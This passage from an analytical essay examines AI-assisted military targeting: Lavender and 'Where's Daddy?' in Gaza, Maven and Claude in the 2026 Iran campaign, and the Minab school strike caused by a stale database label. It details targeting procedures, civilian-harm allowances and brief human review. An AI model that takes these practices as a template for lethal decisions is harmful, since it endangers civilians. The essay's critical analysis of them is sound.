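This may be about right on average across the neighbourhood but badly wrong for the houses that the army attacked. Families tend to leave together, so a house with ten residents is likely to contain either ten people or none. The army attacked after a tracking program, "Where's Daddy?", indicated that the marked man had come home, which is evidence that his family had stayed. In such a house the better estimate is ten, or more if relatives have moved in. An officer applying a limit of five would approve an attack that the limit should have ruled out.

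The tracking could also fail because time could pass between the alert and the attack. Officers told Abraham of bombs that killed a family after the target had left, without anyone having checked again whether he was there.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

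The dispute is partly about words. Combining phone records, contacts and group membership in a database to rate people is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, whatever the database's owner calls it. The disagreement about what analysts did is more substantial. The army's rule and the officers' 20 seconds could both be accurate if the rule describes what the procedure required and the 20 seconds describes what happened on a busy night. Records of how long analysts had each file open and how often they rejected one would settle the disagreement, but the army has not published them.

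Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths by the ceasefire of October 2025, without separating civilians from fighters. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when the ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and a list of names omits dead fighters whom nobody identified. No public record links these deaths to particular recommendations from Gospel or Lavender, so there is no way to calculate how many people would have died if analysts had produced the targets by hand.

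### Iran and the Maven Smart System

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had become a system for planning a whole air campaign. Lyngaas, a CNN reporter, writes that AI tools including Claude sifted satellite data and intercepted signals to flag potential targets for commanders. According to Lindsay, Claude also helped planners set priorities. Neither account shows how much Claude's suggestions influenced the order of attack.

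O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the number of targets struck passed 1,000 in the first 24 hours and reached 13,000 after a month. That is an average of about 430 a day, almost the same as in the first five weeks in Gaza. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led U.S. Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted".

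Iran had not given in by late November and was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said the software mainly served to produce as many valuable targets as possible and did not assess whether striking more of them would win the war.

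This resembles the argument over ball bearings in 1943, because thousands of accurate strikes cannot make up for a wrong forecast of how the enemy will respond. Iran's endurance is not evidence that the software ranked targets badly, because even a perfect ranking would have failed if no set of air attacks could have produced the result the administration wanted.

By mid-March, the war had killed at least 1,255 people in Iran, according to reports cited in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). Senator Luján's office (2026) released a letter to the Pentagon listing several attacks that American forces carried out or may have carried out. One was a missile attack on a school and sports hall in Lamerd that killed at least 21 people. Another hit a major highway bridge, reportedly killing eight people and injuring more than a hundred, although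 according to the letter the bridge's loss did not "provide any military advantage". If that is right, the mistake was judging the bridge worth attacking, not misidentifying it. It is unclear from the letter whether software proposed the attack.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab. In March, the head of a UN fact-finding mission said that more than 168 people had died (UN News, 2026). The mission later put the toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as 175.

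The mission concluded that an American attack had destroyed the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. By March, Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, the New York Times reported at the time. Cooper ordered a fuller investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack.

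The Pentagon has not released the findings, so what is known about the causes comes from leaks. A letter from a group of senators, published in July by Senator Schiff's office (2026), summarises the press reports. The site had once been a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noted that it appeared to have become a school, but entered the remark in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated that database. Before the attack, the system displayed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, and people reportedly ignored them for "expediency".

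Bloomberg later published an account of the software's role, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of it, the military's records still labelled the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. The summary also said that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

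If these reports are accurate, AI played a part but was not the source of the mistake. The wrong label was in the database years before the war, and officers working from paper lists could have made the same attack. A very similar mistake occurred in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had the wrong location for the intended target and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's current address.

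Software can make an old mistake look better supported than it is. An officer who sees a military label in the database and a recommendation from Maven may think two sources agree. If Maven relied on the label, there is only one source, and the recommendation would have been just as strong if the label were wrong. An independent check would need different evidence, such as a recent satellite image. People ignored the system's warnings about old intelligence, which were its most useful output.

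The pace may also have mattered because a force that can attack more of its target list at once will also attack more of the places listed by mistake. A former naval site in a provincial city was probably not among the most important targets in Iran. A force able to attack only 200 places on the first day might have left it out, and the false label would then have done no harm that day.

But speed on the day cannot explain why nobody checked beforehand. Fixed targets can be checked in advance, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If checking each of 1,000 fixed targets against a recent image took ten minutes, the whole job would take about 167 hours, or little more than one eight-hour shift for 20 analysts. Ten times as much work would have taken them about two weeks. Skipping such a check implies a judgement, conscious or not, that the time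 was worth more than the lives the check might save.

It would help if the targeting database took in remarks from other intelligence tools, and if the planning software left out any target whose information was older than a set limit until a named officer had cleared it. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm specialist who criticised the American casualty estimates, told O'Connor that such features are rare because militaries seldom ask for them. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

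### The hearing and the promise of human review

In March, House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, Common Dreams reported. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the broader military use of AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon.

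Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Feldstein later described the time operators have to review a target as "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure and was not involved in the planning. No review time reported for Iran is as specific as the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

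The administration says that people make the decisions. President Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. Hegseth told a Senate committee that spring that AI gave the United States an advantage in many areas, including targeting cycles. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to attack the school, but that was his own assessment, not a finding.

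Petraeus is probably right, and nobody has reported that Maven launched the missiles. But a promise that a human will decide leaves open the important questions of what the officer who approved the attack could see, whether the warning about old intelligence was on the officer's screen, and how many other targets the officer approved in the same hour.

The Pentagon's report might, but it was still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. Cooper's investigators reportedly submitted it in April, and in October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Congress was also considering controls on software that helps plan strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who links the proposal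 to the heavy use of such systems in Iran.

### Which part of the decision failed

Identifying a target is a prediction, but misidentifications have different causes from a blast model's errors, so the table lists the two separately. The evidence for some of the errors in the table comes from leaks or anonymous testimony.

| Kind of error | Reported example | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who is nearby | Houses in Gaza that held more people than the formula allowed for | A rule of thumb built into software |
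| Identifying the target | The labourers' vehicle at Barisha | A commander's reading of a correct detection |
| Identifying the target | People whom Lavender wrongly marked as militants | Software, followed by a brief human check |
| Old data | The school in Minab | A database that staff did not update, which Maven then used |
| Valuing the target or the harm | An allowance of up to 20 civilians for a junior militant in Gaza | An order from commanders |
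| Valuing the target or the harm | The highway bridge in Iran | Unknown |

None of the main examples involves a weapon that missed or a warhead that did more damage than expected. The missiles in Minab, for example, hit the building they were aimed at. The worst known failures therefore occurred outside the part of the decision that engineers can compute best, although a destroyed school is also easier for investigators to find than a bomb that landed 30 m off target in an empty field.

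As far as anyone knows, people made all the errors in judging how much civilian harm to accept, and the largest, in Gaza, was deliberate policy. This counts against the view that civilians are safe as long as people make these judgments. But software would not necessarily have set a better limit on civilian harm, because the same commanders would have chosen the limit it used.

Target production became too fast for people to compare targets individually. A commander could take a week over each target at 50 a year, but at 430 a day, a single board working ten hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. In practice commanders have to rank categories, such as air defences before depots, and leave the order within each category to junior staff or software.

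Ranking also matters less when a force can attack almost everything on its list, because it then determines only which targets come first. What the force destroys depends on the standard for getting onto the list. Officers told Abraham that the army ran through its targets in Gaza quickly and that their superiors shouted at them to bring more. The list in Iran was mostly exhausted by July, so American planners also had to choose between stopping and lowering the standard. In Gaza, much of that standard was the score at which Lavender marked someone as a militant. Setting that score looks like a technical task, but it settled a good part of what had been the commander's decision about who was worth attacking.

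If a force attacks its most valuable targets first, a fixed allowance for civilian harm becomes harder to defend as the attacks continue, because the later targets are worth less but may have just as many civilians nearby.

Attacks in Somalia came days apart, unlike those in Gaza and Iran. Civilian harm still rose after the administration loosened the rules, and officers could not blame the number of targets.
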